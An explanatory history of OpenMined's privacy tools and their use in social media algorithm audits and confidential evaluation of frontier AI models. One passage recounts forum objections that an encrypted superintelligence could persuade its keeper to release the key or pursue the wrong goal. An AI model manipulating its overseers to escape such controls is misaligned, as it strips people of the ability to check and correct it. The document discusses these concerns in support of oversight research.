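# OpenMined's shift from privacy tools to AI governance, 2021–2024

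## OpenMined in 2021: tools for studying data without seeing it

OpenMined is a nonprofit organisation and volunteer community that builds open-source software for answering questions about data users cannot see. Andrew Trask, a machine learning researcher who was a doctoral student at Oxford by 2018, started it in 2017, in July according to AI Ecosystem's company directory entry, *OpenMined Company*. Its main product is PySyft, a Python library that lets researchers send code to data held on its owner's server. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how, by 2024, OpenMined had also helped outside researchers study social media platforms' recommendation algorithms and had worked with the British government's AI Safety Institute to try out a way of evaluating AI models.

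OpenMined's descriptions of itself varied. The directory entry, which is undated but seems to preserve early wording, gives the mission as making "privacy-preserving deep learning technology accessible" to the consumers who supply data and the practitioners who train models on it. In March 2019, TWIML's podcast page *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Data Science with Andrew Trask* described a community working on "secure, privacy-preserving, value-aligned artificial intelligence". A later TWIML episode page, *Secure and Private Deep Learning with PySyft*, left out values and gave the aim as "lowering the barrier-to-entry to private AI technologies". OpenMined used nearly the same phrase in 2021 to recruit student programmers through Google Summer of Code, in *Lowering the barrier of entry to privacy preserving technology*.

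By then OpenMined had more than 11,000 members, up from about 7,000 at the time of the second podcast. It offered standalone courses on privacy, developed with the United Nations, Oxford University and the PyTorch software project, with guest speakers such as Cynthia Dwork, a co-inventor of differential privacy. Several of the 2021 student projects connected PySyft to NumPy, pandas and scikit-learn, packages that data scientists already used.

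### Why the data stays locked up

Hospitals, companies and public agencies hold records that researchers could learn from, but they often have good reasons not to share them, such as protecting the people in the records or avoiding creating a competitor. Both concerns arise because nobody can take back a copy. Once a hospital has sent a file to a university, it has no technical means of limiting what the university does with it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copy problem. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of DukeMTMC, a public dataset containing the faces of people who had not given permission. After the dataset was withdrawn, copies stayed online and researchers kept publishing papers that used them.

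Removing names does not solve this. OpenMined's *Privacy-Preserving Tech* cites a Mayo Clinic experiment in which researchers reconstructed faces from the brain scans of 84 volunteers, and a face recognition program matched 70 of them to the right photograph. It also cites an estimate by the security expert Bruce Schneier that gender, date of birth and city are enough to identify about half of the US population. OpenMined's approach was to leave the data where it was and send the question to it.

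### A request from start to finish

The first working version of these tools, from around 2020, was designed for two people. In OpenMined's *Duet & OpenGrid*, a data owner and a researcher each open a Python notebook, an interactive page for running code, and connect the notebooks over the internet. The owner loads some numbers, and the researcher gets a pointer, a stand-in that accepts ordinary commands but holds no data. If the researcher asks for a sum, the owner's machine does the addition and the researcher receives a pointer to the answer. To read the answer, the researcher files a request with a name and a reason, which the owner accepts or refuses.

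Duet required the data owner to be present, usually on a video call, so it suited only short pieces of work. Later versions of PySyft replaced the call with a written code request. OpenMined's *Code API (.code)* shows an example of such a request in August 2024, and the audits of social media platforms relied on them. OpenMined's tutorial follows a fictional researcher, Rachel, and a fictional laboratory manager, Owen, who owns a breast cancer dataset.

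Owen puts the real dataset on his server along with a mock version that has the same structure but artificial contents. In OpenMined's *Part 3*, Rachel logs in and can open only the mock version. She uses it to write a short program that trains a simple classifier on three quarters of the records, tests it on the rest and returns two accuracy figures. She runs the program on the mock data to check that it works, though the figures it produces there are meaningless. She then submits the program as a code request, which lists the tables the program may read, along with a description of her study. If she tries to run it on the real data before Owen has answered, PySyft returns an error.

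In OpenMined's *Part 4*, Owen reads the description and the code, and checks that the code follows his rules on releasing data and contains nothing malicious. He then runs it on the mock data, runs it on the real data, and approves it. In *Part 5*, Rachel calls her program again and this time gets the two real accuracy figures, without ever having seen a patient's record.

Most of the protection in this exchange comes from Owen reading the code before he approves it. If he approved a program that returned a hundred patient records instead of two accuracy figures, it would also run. OpenMined's beginner's tutorial, *PySyft*, uses a demonstration server that approves every request automatically, and warns that such a server places no limit on what an outsider can ask. A recent outside assessment, *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), gives PySyft full marks for letting owners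 control access, but notes that a result is no longer linked to its code request once the researcher has retrieved it. This makes it harder to check later where a figure came from.

### Federated learning, shared secrets and noise

The owner's approval does little to help a study that needs data from ten hospitals at once, and it cannot guarantee that a harmless-looking answer reveals nothing sensitive. To address these problems, OpenMined used privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which allow computation on sensitive information while limiting what anyone learns from it. *A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning* (Ryffel, Trask and colleagues, 2018) had presented a single interface in PySyft for three of these technologies.

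Federated learning trains one model on data held in many places without moving the data. For example, a central server sends the model to several hospitals, and each hospital trains it on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) points out that this does not fully guarantee privacy, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and someone may later extract them.

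Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. OpenMined's *Encrypted Deep Learning Classification with PyTorch & PySyft* uses a version called additive sharing. Suppose one hospital has 120 cases of a disease and another has 85, and all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000. The first hospital splits 120 into three random-looking shares, 417, 903 and 800, which add up to 2,120 and so to 120 after wrapping. The second splits 85 into 250, 640 and 195. Three computers each receive one share from each hospital and add the two, giving 667, 543 and 995. Those add up to 2,205, which wraps to 205, the correct total. No single computer has learned either hospital's number. Calculations more complicated than a sum require a great deal of traffic between the computers.

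Neither technique restricts what the final answer reveals. If a hospital publishes a count of 120 on Monday and 119 on Tuesday, after one known patient has left, everybody learns that patient's diagnosis. Differential privacy deals with this by adding calibrated noise to results. In the standard definition, given by Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth in their 2014 textbook on the subject, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

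Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

One person's presence in the data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A small ε (epsilon) means strong privacy.

One person can change a count by at most 1, so adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell-like curve, with scale 1/ε is enough. Take ε = 0.5, which gives a scale of 2. If the hospital's true count is 120 and the noise is +3, it publishes 123. Without one of the patients with the disease, the true count would have been 119, and publishing 123 would have required noise of +4. The hospital is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely to publish 123 with that patient in the data as without. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the patient was in the data can therefore become at most 62% confident. The count is still useful, since the published figure is within 6 of the true count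 95% of the time. At ε = 0.1 the factor falls to 1.11, but the 95% range widens to 30 either way. The privacy loss also adds up over repeated questions. Ten counts at ε = 0.5 use a total of 5, which raises the factor to e^5, or about 148, and makes the privacy guarantee weak.

Noise can also improve the data. OpenMined's *Yes, privacy is worth the effort. Here's why*, published in June 2021, gives the example of a social scientist who asks people whether they have cheated on a partner. Each respondent flips a coin and answers honestly if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again, and the second flip determines whether they say yes or no. A yes doesn't prove that the respondent cheated, so people have less reason to lie. If 35% say yes, the scientist subtracts the 25% expected from the coin flips and doubles the remainder to estimate that 20% have cheated.

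It is less clear how much of this PySyft itself supplied. *A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning* presented differential privacy as something the software made possible, and reported a significant loss of speed. In *Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2020), the makers of a competing framework, who had an interest in criticizing PySyft, called it complex to use and found that it had no differential privacy mechanism of its own. When Hall and colleagues needed differential privacy a year later, they used Opacus, a library from Facebook, which is consistent with that criticism.

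### Structured transparency

By 2020 OpenMined had a collection of techniques but no general account of what they were for. Trask and four colleagues set one out in a paper that December. Four of the five listed OpenMined as an affiliation, and three, including Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, listed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. The paper starts from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view of privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces an advance decision about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. Secret ballots do this by making the count public while hiding each person's vote. Bomb-sniffing dogs do it too, because they can clear a bag without revealing its contents.

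The paper divides such a system into five parts. For example, a researcher might want to calculate the average weight of newborns in a city using records from several hospitals.

- Input privacy means that the hospitals can contribute their records to the calculation without showing them to the researcher, to each other or to whoever runs the computers. Secure multi-party computation provides this.
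- Output privacy means that the researcher cannot work backwards from the average to the weight of a particular baby. This is the job of differential privacy.
- Input verification lets the researcher check that the records really come from the hospitals, for instance through a digital signature.
- Output verification lets the researcher check that the average is the result of the calculation requested, and not of a shortcut or a mistake.
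- Flow governance settles who can change the arrangement. The hospitals might share that power with a funder and a patients' group, so that no one of them could release more data alone.

Privacy and verification usually conflict, because an inspector has to look at something in order to check it. A bouncer who needs only a birth date, for example, sees the whole driving licence. A trusted inspector could also misuse the information, so somebody has to watch the inspector. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptography can reduce this conflict by proving a single fact about information that stays hidden. In one of their examples, an outside auditor tests a bank's credit scoring algorithm for fairness while the algorithm remains secret. So in 2020, OpenMined's main theoretical text already applied the tools to checking algorithms as well as to studying data.

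The paper discusses how to enforce a chosen flow of information and leaves aside which flows are good. It says that one must always ask of an ideal flow, "ideal for whom?" A company could use all of these techniques and still manipulate its customers.

Rachel's request to Owen is incomplete when measured against the five parts. It hides the records from her and gives Owen alone the power to decide. Output privacy depends on his judgement of her code. The tutorial includes no step for her to verify that his table is complete and unaltered. This hardly matters between a researcher and a friendly laboratory, but it would matter a good deal if Owen's employer were the subject of the study.

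Hall and colleagues presented Syft 0.5 in April 2021. Its design goal was structured transparency, and they graded their own experiment on the five parts of that goal. In the experiment, one person has a private image and wants a prediction from another party's private model. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The image owner's computer runs the first layers of the model without encryption, then encrypts the intermediate result and sends it to the model's owner, who finishes the calculation on the encrypted numbers. Shifting more layers to the image owner's side cut the computing time from 4.17 seconds to 97 milliseconds and roughly halved the amount of data sent. It also revealed more of the model to the image owner, and sharing too many layers leaves the model open to theft.

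Encryption provided input privacy, and digital credentials established who the parties were. Output verification, which an auditor of someone else's algorithm would need, was the weakest part. The image owner had to rely on the authority that had issued the other side's credential, and the authors conceded that this "isn't fine-grained trust". The software was also far from stable. A November 2021 notice on Ryffel's older post, *Encrypted Training with PyTorch + PySyft*, warned that code written for the version described in the post would probably no longer run, and announced a new release meant for production use.

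### AI safety as an early aim

Trask had connected encryption with AI safety before OpenMined existed. His March 2017 tutorial, "Building Safe A.I." (Trask, 2017), began from the fear that a very powerful AI might choose to harm humanity. He encrypted the neural network itself, whereas others had trained networks on encrypted data. He used homomorphic encryption, which allows addition and multiplication on numbers that remain encrypted. Neural networks mostly add and multiply, and he used a short polynomial to approximate the one function that required more than that. He demonstrated the method on a toy logic problem and on film reviews. A thief who copied such a network could not use it, and its predictions would be unreadable until a human with the secret key chose to decrypt them.

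Readers on the forum LessWrong doubted that this would control a superintelligence. In the discussion under *Building Safe A.I*, one commenter objected that the system could persuade its keeper to hand over the key. Another said that the worry is an AI pursuing the wrong goal, and that being unable to read its outputs would not correct the goal. These are good objections, and results from a toy network on film reviews could not refute them. A third commenter thought the method might still help protect an AI from tampering by bad actors. The more modest use, letting others work with a model without giving it away, is the one that recurs in OpenMined's later work.

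The programme for a 2018 talk by Trask at a conference run by O'Reilly and Intel listed homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation, federated learning and differential privacy as "fundamental tools of technical AI safety". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published in April 2020, examined how outsiders could check what AI developers say about their systems. It recommended third-party audits, urged developers to support open-source privacy projects, including OpenMined, and suggested that encrypted computation could let developers share sensitive models for auditing more securely. Trask was one of its many co-authors, as were Théo Ryffel, who had written the 2018 PySyft paper with him, and Emma Bluemke, who would publish the structured transparency paper with him in December 2020.

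Since 2017, the emphasis had moved from helping an owner keep control of a dangerous model to letting outsiders check the owner. However, the report is weaker evidence about OpenMined than about Trask, because it lists him under Oxford and states that most of its authors contributed to particular sections and do not necessarily endorse the rest. The structured transparency paper is more closely linked to OpenMined. It credits more than two years of research and conversation among people in AI safety and privacy around OpenMined and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI's page *Andrew Trask* lists him as an affiliate. Eric Drexler, a long-standing writer on advanced AI, proposed the name "structured transparency".

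Little of this appeared in OpenMined's public descriptions of its work in 2021. Its Google Summer of Code listing gives privacy, encrypted computation, federated learning, structured transparency and differential privacy as its topics, and doesn't mention AI safety or audits. The listing was written for student programmers, so the omission may not mean much. OpenMined's June 2021 essay on the benefits of privacy has a passage on "more aligned AI", but it argues that people who control their own data have the bargaining power to press technology companies to build products that serve them.

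## Auditing social media algorithms, 2022–2024

An algorithm audit is an investigation of how an algorithm behaves in use, usually to find out whether it harms people or treats some of them unfairly. On a social media platform, auditors mostly study the recommender algorithm, the system that chooses which posts, videos or jobs each user sees. Platforms run such studies themselves. In June 2023, OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* gave two reasons for letting outsiders run them too: outsiders can check the company's claims about its system and ask questions the company has overlooked.

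With PySyft, an audit follows the same steps as Rachel's breast cancer study, with a log of the platform's recommendations in place of the patient records. But Owen had little stake in whether Rachel's classifier was accurate, whereas an audit can embarrass a platform or lead to new regulation. The platform still chooses the data, reads every question in advance and runs the code. Although PySyft protects the data owner from a careless or dishonest researcher, an auditor also needs protection from a dishonest owner.

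### The Twitter partnership

In January 2022 Twitter and OpenMined announced that they would test whether outsiders could study Twitter's data in this way. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* explained why companies might reasonably turn auditors away. For example, publishing a spam filter would help spammers get around it, and testing the filter under real conditions would mean opening people's inboxes. OpenMined thought structured transparency could solve both problems, but said it was still testing this.

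In October 2021, Twitter released a study led by Ferenc Huszár that compared users whose feeds were arranged by its recommender algorithm with a control group who saw tweets in reverse chronological order. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Other researchers had limited ability to replicate the study because it relied on internal records of how people used the service, and Twitter could safely share only aggregate figures. The partnership's first goal was to reproduce the findings on synthetic data, which are artificial records that resemble the real ones. Twitter hoped to open the real data later. Success on synthetic data would have shown that the software could handle the analysis, but it would not have confirmed anything about Twitter's algorithm.

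In June 2022 the White House asked the public for advice on PETs, and OpenMined's *RFI Response* gave more details of the project. The project used a private set of 1 billion tweets that researchers could not get through Twitter's API, the interface outside programs use to request data. Researchers would work with a synthetic version of the data and see their results through a differential privacy system that tracked a separate privacy budget for each Twitter user.

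Giving each user a separate privacy budget lets researchers ask more questions. Suppose the limit is ε = 5 and each count uses 0.5. If the whole dataset shared one budget, ten counts of tweets about British politicians would use it up, and a researcher interested in Japan couldn't ask anything. With separate budgets, those counts would draw only on the budgets of users whose tweets they included, so most Japanese users' budgets would remain untouched. The budgets have to stay secret, because a depleted one would give a clue to what its user had tweeted about.

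In the submission, Trask and his co-author Matt Prewitt, an OpenMined adviser, also made a political argument for this kind of work. They argued that only the operators of social media platforms, blockchain networks and law enforcement agencies held the information needed to see how those systems affected the public. The operators might lack the expertise to study these effects, and some had an incentive not to. Researchers, civil society groups and regulators therefore needed access, which PETs could provide while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property. Trask and Prewitt predicted that a successful Twitter pilot would change expectations across the industry, and that platforms offering less access would lose "the fig leaves of privacy, security, or trade secrets". They also called the project experimental and said the usefulness of its findings on political discourse remained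 to be seen.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. He fired the teams in charge of transparency and closed the free research API, according to *Twitter's Transparency Theater*, a commentary by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. The fired teams included the ethics team that had driven the partnership. Researchers who had collected more than 3 million tweets a day for free now faced prices starting at $42,000 a month for 50 million tweets. Twitter published some of its recommender code in March 2023, but without the model and data that outsiders would need to see why one tweet ranked above another.

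Accounts differ on whether OpenMined completed a pilot with Twitter. Beers and Toner mention "similar collaborations with Twitter and LinkedIn" alongside the 2023 pilot at the video platform Dailymotion. The UK government's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a catalogue entry written from OpenMined's point of view, lists deployments at Dailymotion and LinkedIn only. OpenMined also left Twitter out in July 2025 when it named the social media companies where researchers had used its tools. Its *for AI Auditors* page still links to Twitter's 2022 announcement, but to no results. Most likely, the partners built part of the system but never completed an audit with it, and Beers and Toner included Twitter because it had helped launch the wider initiative.

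### The Christchurch Call initiative

That initiative grew out of the attack of 15 March 2019, when a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed it live on Facebook. A New Zealand government report found that online content had helped to radicalise him. Two months after the attack, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies committed to eliminating terrorist and violent extremist content online. The companies agreed to review whether their algorithms drove users towards it. InternetNZ's *Realising the potential of the Christchurch Call* reports that several speakers at the Call's 2022 summit complained that there had been little progress on this review and that outsiders had too little data to audit the algorithms.

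*Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) explains why recommender algorithms were suspected of leading some users towards extremism. A recommender learns what a user likes from the user's reactions to items it has already chosen, so it can reinforce its earlier predictions and narrow what the user sees. People also tend to share angry messages about political opponents. Over many rounds, these two tendencies could make some users more extreme. Nobody knew whether this happened on real platforms, so the group, working for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, proposed a study to find out.

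The New Zealand government put them in touch with Twitter, which informally offered to run the study as part of its work with OpenMined. Those talks lapsed, but the idea of using OpenMined's software returned in September 2022, when Ardern announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes in New York. The partners were New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft, with OpenMined developing the software. RNZ's *PM Jacinda Ardern announces initiative to research social media algorithms* (2022) put the cost at about US$1.5 million over nine months, funded by New Zealand and Microsoft. Microsoft's *Expanding our commitments to countering violent extremism online* (2022) pledged $500,000 and described the first pilot as a "proof of function".

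Google was not taking part. Neither were Facebook's owner, Meta, and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, and the messaging app Telegram had never been part of the plan, as RNZ's *Christchurch Call pushes against the algorithms* (2022) pointed out. Ardern defended research as a first step, saying that governments would find it very hard to regulate something "so poorly understood". Evan Henshaw-Plath, who had helped create the company that Twitter grew out of, replied that only regulation would change how the platforms behaved.

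### What the researchers found

The first phase ended on 11 November 2023, almost fourteen months after the announcement. Four external researchers had queried data at Microsoft's LinkedIn and the French platform Dailymotion. One began by producing descriptive statistics for both platforms, which the others could build their projects on. Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia published the technical report in 2024. Its assessment of the software was not entirely independent, because Bandy also co-wrote OpenMined's 2023 audit tutorial and Buckley co-wrote its later work on secure enclaves.

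LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows of data on public posts. According to OpenDP, a project that makes differential privacy software, each row recorded the post that the algorithm had ranked first in one user's feed during one session. LinkedIn required the researchers to write their queries with OpenDP's library, and LinkedIn's data managers set a privacy budget for each query. The researchers could study what reached the top of people's feeds, but they would have learned little about the posts that the algorithm placed lower or left out.

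Dailymotion provided records of 10 million video recommendations, which linked details such as a video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm had recommended it. The researchers asked whether videos with high scores for sexual suggestiveness got more promotion than others. They sent Dailymotion their code with an explanation of the method, and the company approved it. They found that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

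It is unclear how far differential privacy protected Dailymotion's users. The UK government's catalogue entry describes queries to both platforms as differentially private, with PySyft enforcing the privacy budget automatically. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), which has an appendix on the two audits, reports that Dailymotion chose to approve each query by hand instead. But it also describes one of the Dailymotion calculations as differentially private. If approval by hand was the main safeguard, users' privacy depended largely on a reviewer noticing when a result revealed too much.

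The top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of all recommendations, and OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* contrasted this with a more even distribution at LinkedIn. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item gets the same number of recommendations and close to 1 when a single item gets nearly all of them. Dailymotion's main algorithm scored 0.68 and LinkedIn's AI ranker 0.31. The two Dailymotion figures are consistent, since the coefficient would be 0.65 if the top tenth took 75% and all other videos shared the rest equally. LinkedIn's traditional ranker scored 0.28, so the newer AI ranker seems to have made little difference to concentration.

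These figures do not show that Dailymotion's algorithm is unfair. A few videos attract most of the viewers on many video sites, and a proper test would compare the recommendations with what people would have watched without them. Dailymotion is also hard to compare with LinkedIn, whose log covered only the first post in each session and whose users see many posts from people they know. Still, outsiders obtained the 75% figure without receiving a copy of the records needed to calculate it, which only Dailymotion had.

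### Radicalisation

The pilots produced no evidence on radicalisation. Besides suggestive videos and concentration, OpenMined's summary of the findings mentions a study of how LinkedIn distributed job postings across industries. Yet when OpenMined announced in 2025 that the project would appear at the AI Action Summit in Paris, it described the work as part of an effort to understand and mitigate "algorithmic radicalization". The Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) gives the initiative the same purpose. Both describe the initiative's goal accurately.

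Such evidence would require a study like the one Knott and colleagues had proposed. Platforms routinely test different versions of a recommender on different groups of users. Researchers could compare how often each group engaged with extremist material, or with related material such as hate speech. Because each user gets a version at random, a difference between the groups would point to the algorithm as the cause. Researchers cannot separate an algorithm's influence from users' existing tastes using only a log of what that algorithm recommended. They would probably need old logs for the comparison, because platforms delete terrorist content once they identify it.

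Even this experiment would cover only what happens on the platform. OpenMined's tutorial notes that a company rarely knows what happens to people after they close its app, and proposes combining platform data with records held by other organisations. The technical report also suggests adding other data sources and tracking how content spreads between platforms.

In the initiative's defence, Microsoft had called the pilot a proof of function from the start, and it makes sense to test new software on less sensitive questions. Knott and colleagues doubted that the software had to come first. They pointed out that Huszár's study had managed without PETs and that their own would use the same methods, so waiting for new tools could delay findings that lawmakers needed. However, Huszár's study was Twitter's own. When Knott's group discussed its proposal with companies and governments, the privacy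 worries were mainly about what outside researchers working inside a company would see, which PySyft addresses. But the delay did matter, because Twitter had stopped being a willing partner by the time the pilots ended.

### The owner's veto

According to the UK government's catalogue entry, the pilots show that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI systems. Beers and Toner similarly argue that companies can no longer use these concerns as conclusive excuses. The pilots support part of this claim. Two companies let outsiders analyse sensitive records without handing over copies, and Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion and the researchers avoided an extensive legal review.

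But both companies volunteered, and LinkedIn's owner was paying for part of the project. According to the catalogue entry, PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. The researchers also studied logs of what the algorithms had recommended, and a company may guard the algorithm itself much more closely. The pilots therefore show only that privacy need not prevent an audit of a cooperative platform's logs.

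A less cooperative platform could frustrate an audit by leaving out relevant data or refusing the research question. Beers and Toner note that in every deployment so far, the owner had the right to approve or deny all research questions. This right can shape an audit even if the owner never refuses a question, because researchers have a reason to propose questions they expect the owner to approve.

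The platform could also cheat. OpenMined concedes in its tutorial that in the simplest setup, the auditor must trust that the data "haven't been faked, swapped, or otherwise tampered with". It also told Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, that the auditor has to trust the company to run the code on the real data without changing it. OpenMined proposed a public registry where platforms would record digital fingerprints of their software and data, so that an auditor could later check that the system under test matched the one in use. The registry would expose a swapped algorithm, but it could not force a platform to take part.

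### Access by law

The fig leaf argument relied on public pressure, because platforms that still refused access once a safe method existed would appear to be hiding something. Twitter's retreat showed how easily a company could withstand that pressure. Voluntary cooperation has since become harder. In *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety*, Ash (2026), chief executive of the Christchurch Call Foundation, describes forums that struggle to keep participants as attention and money move to AI.

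Laws can stop platforms from refusing access, and the European Union has gone furthest. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires large platforms to let researchers analyse publicly accessible data and to give vetted researchers access to private data (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025). The detailed rules for private data took effect in October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which can order the platform to provide what they need. If the platform believes this would endanger its security or trade secrets, it can ask the regulator to amend the request, but it must propose another way of giving access. Platforms could propose remote queries through software such as PySyft, so OpenMined's tools may prove more useful when the law requires access than they were in persuading companies to grant it voluntarily. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter,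 €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

The United States has no equivalent. In December 2021, a group of senators announced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to supply internal data to projects vetted by the National Science Foundation. It was still a proposal when Beers and Toner recommended it as a backstop in 2025. In June 2025, Britain gave its government the power to create an access scheme. Ofcom then set out three options: clarifying the existing law, placing new duties on platforms, or giving an independent intermediary the power to manage access. In New Zealand, a parliamentary committee recommended compulsory algorithm transparency and an independent regulator in March 2026, according to Amnesty International's *Select Committee calls for online platform transparency and accountability*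 (2026).

OpenMined supports legal powers of this kind. In its comments to Ofcom, it welcomed the regulator's new right to demand information but objected to plans to reserve audits for the more complex cases, arguing that most audits would then come only after serious harm. The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits every year, but *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026) found that the auditors' approaches and results were inconsistent and that they lacked methods advanced enough to assess complex algorithms.

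## External scrutiny of frontier AI models, 2023–2024

The audits at Dailymotion and LinkedIn studied records of what an algorithm had already done. In its June 2023 tutorial, OpenMined called such records the best evidence of an AI system's influence on the world, because testing a model directly means guessing how people will use it. Evaluators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, often have to make that guess. Governments want to know, before anyone tries, whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. They cannot learn this from logs of past use, so evaluators need to put their own questions to the model.

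Those questions can be as sensitive as the model. A detailed test of whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous might itself help someone do it. Even harmless questions lose their value if the developer sees them, because a model that has trained on a test can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 language models. The developer wants to protect the model's weights, the numbers a model learns during training, because they cost a great deal to produce and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's controls.

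The usual arrangements protect either the evaluator's questions or the developer's weights, but not both. If the evaluator sends questions through the developer's API, the developer receives them as plain text. It may promise not to store them, but the evaluator cannot check, and the questions could leak into later training data by accident. If the developer hands over the weights, it has to trust the evaluator not to copy or lose them. Trask and colleagues know of no frontier developer that has handed over its weights to keep an outsider's test secret.

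### Mutual secrecy and the secure enclave

An evaluation has mutual secrecy if the evaluator never sees the model and the model owner never sees the test data. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argued that existing methods neglect the secrecy of the evaluator's test data, and that without it people will find it hard to trust an evaluation's independence or results.

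Secure multi-party computation could provide mutual secrecy in principle, but the traffic between computers would make it very slow for a large language model. OpenMined turned to the secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing area that hides its contents and can prove which code it ran. The chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts, encrypts the enclave's memory with it, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. The enclave usually runs in a cloud provider's data centre, and the encryption is meant to keep even that provider from reading the data.

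Attestation is proof of which code ran. The chipmaker builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key for signing messages. The chipmaker also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signature. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each layer of software it loads. Changing a single character would change the fingerprint. The chip then signs a report containing the fingerprints and a random number the user has just supplied. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. The user sends their data only if the signature is valid and the fingerprints match those of the software they expected.

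Both parties need to know what a program does before they approve it, because a matching fingerprint confirms only which program the enclave is running. That program could still copy the test questions to the developer. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to learn which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short program that takes both balances, outputs which person is richer and deletes everything. Each checks the enclave's report before sending in a balance. In an AI evaluation, the model and the test questions take the place of the balances.

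The two parties still have to trust others, because the protection fails if the chipmaker and the cloud provider work together against the users or if the chip's secret numbers leak.

### OpenMined's case to governments

OpenMined published "How to audit an AI model owned by someone else" in June 2023, before it had tried the method it described on an AI model. The post compared this method with existing ways of giving outsiders access. In the US government's statistical research centres, for example, a vetted researcher enters a secure building without electronics, writes an analysis, and leaves without the results. An employee reviews the project and sends the results later. An API is cheaper to run but supports only the kinds of question its designers expected. OpenMined presented PySyft's code requests as a more flexible alternative to both.

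The post outlined five versions of this system. The more advanced ones would let auditors ask more kinds of question and verify that they were studying the genuine AI system. The tutorial covered only the simplest, in which an auditor measures the toxicity of responses in a small log from GPT-2, an early language model. The post presented enclaves mainly as a way to combine data from organisations that do not trust each other, such as a hospital and a bank.

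OpenMined made the same argument to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications. The NTIA asked for comments on AI accountability in April 2023 and received more than 1,400. OpenMined's *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability* said that auditors want "answers, not data" and urged policymakers to consider PETs when writing regulations.

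The NTIA's March 2024 report cites OpenMined twice in its chapter on outside access, *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties*. The chapter lists OpenMined among commenters who wanted the government to help outsiders get access, and cites it to support a sentence on how PETs can reduce privacy risks. OpenMined later wrote that its comments had "directly informed" the report, and that the report had cited its case for structured transparency as a way to "balance access with security". In the chapter on access, that phrase comes from GovAI's comment, which the NTIA quotes in a footnote that also cites OpenMined.

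The NTIA also suggested a narrower use of PETs than OpenMined had. It suggested PETs for protecting people whose records an evaluator might see, such as loan applicants, and APIs for protecting companies' trade secrets. OpenMined had argued that PETs could protect trade secrets too.

In autumn 2023 the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which assessed the risks of the most advanced models, named OpenMined as one of 11 partner organisations. Several of the others, such as Apollo Research and Gryphon Scientific, were chosen for their knowledge of particular dangers. According to OpenMined's announcement, its job was to develop and deploy technical infrastructure for safety research across governments and research organisations. The new AI Safety Institute then took over the Taskforce's work and tested OpenMined's enclave system in 2024.

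In November 2023 Trask took part in one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings between senators and outside experts. His *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Trask, 2023) went further than OpenMined's earlier documents. He wrote that PETs had made it possible for an outsider to answer "virtually any statistical question" about an AI system without seeing it. For example, a researcher in New York could combine a platform's records with data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to study whether an AI system harms people's mental health, while both datasets stayed with their owners.

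Trask asked more companies to take part, data holders to make health data and other outside records available through the technology, and regulators to give it an official role. He acknowledged that the existing versions were not yet robust. His main evidence was the Christchurch Call pilots, which had not combined a platform's records with anyone else's, so the mental health study remained a proposal. Statistical questions about a system's users also differ from questions about what a malicious person could do with a model.

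The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its policy roadmap in May 2024. It encouraged Senate committees to support commercial standards for AI audits and to consider incentives for research on PETs as a way to reduce the amount of personal information in AI systems. Its section on transparency focused on what companies should tell the public and did not discuss access for outside researchers. More than 150 experts had attended the forums, so it is hard to know whether Trask influenced even the passage on PETs.

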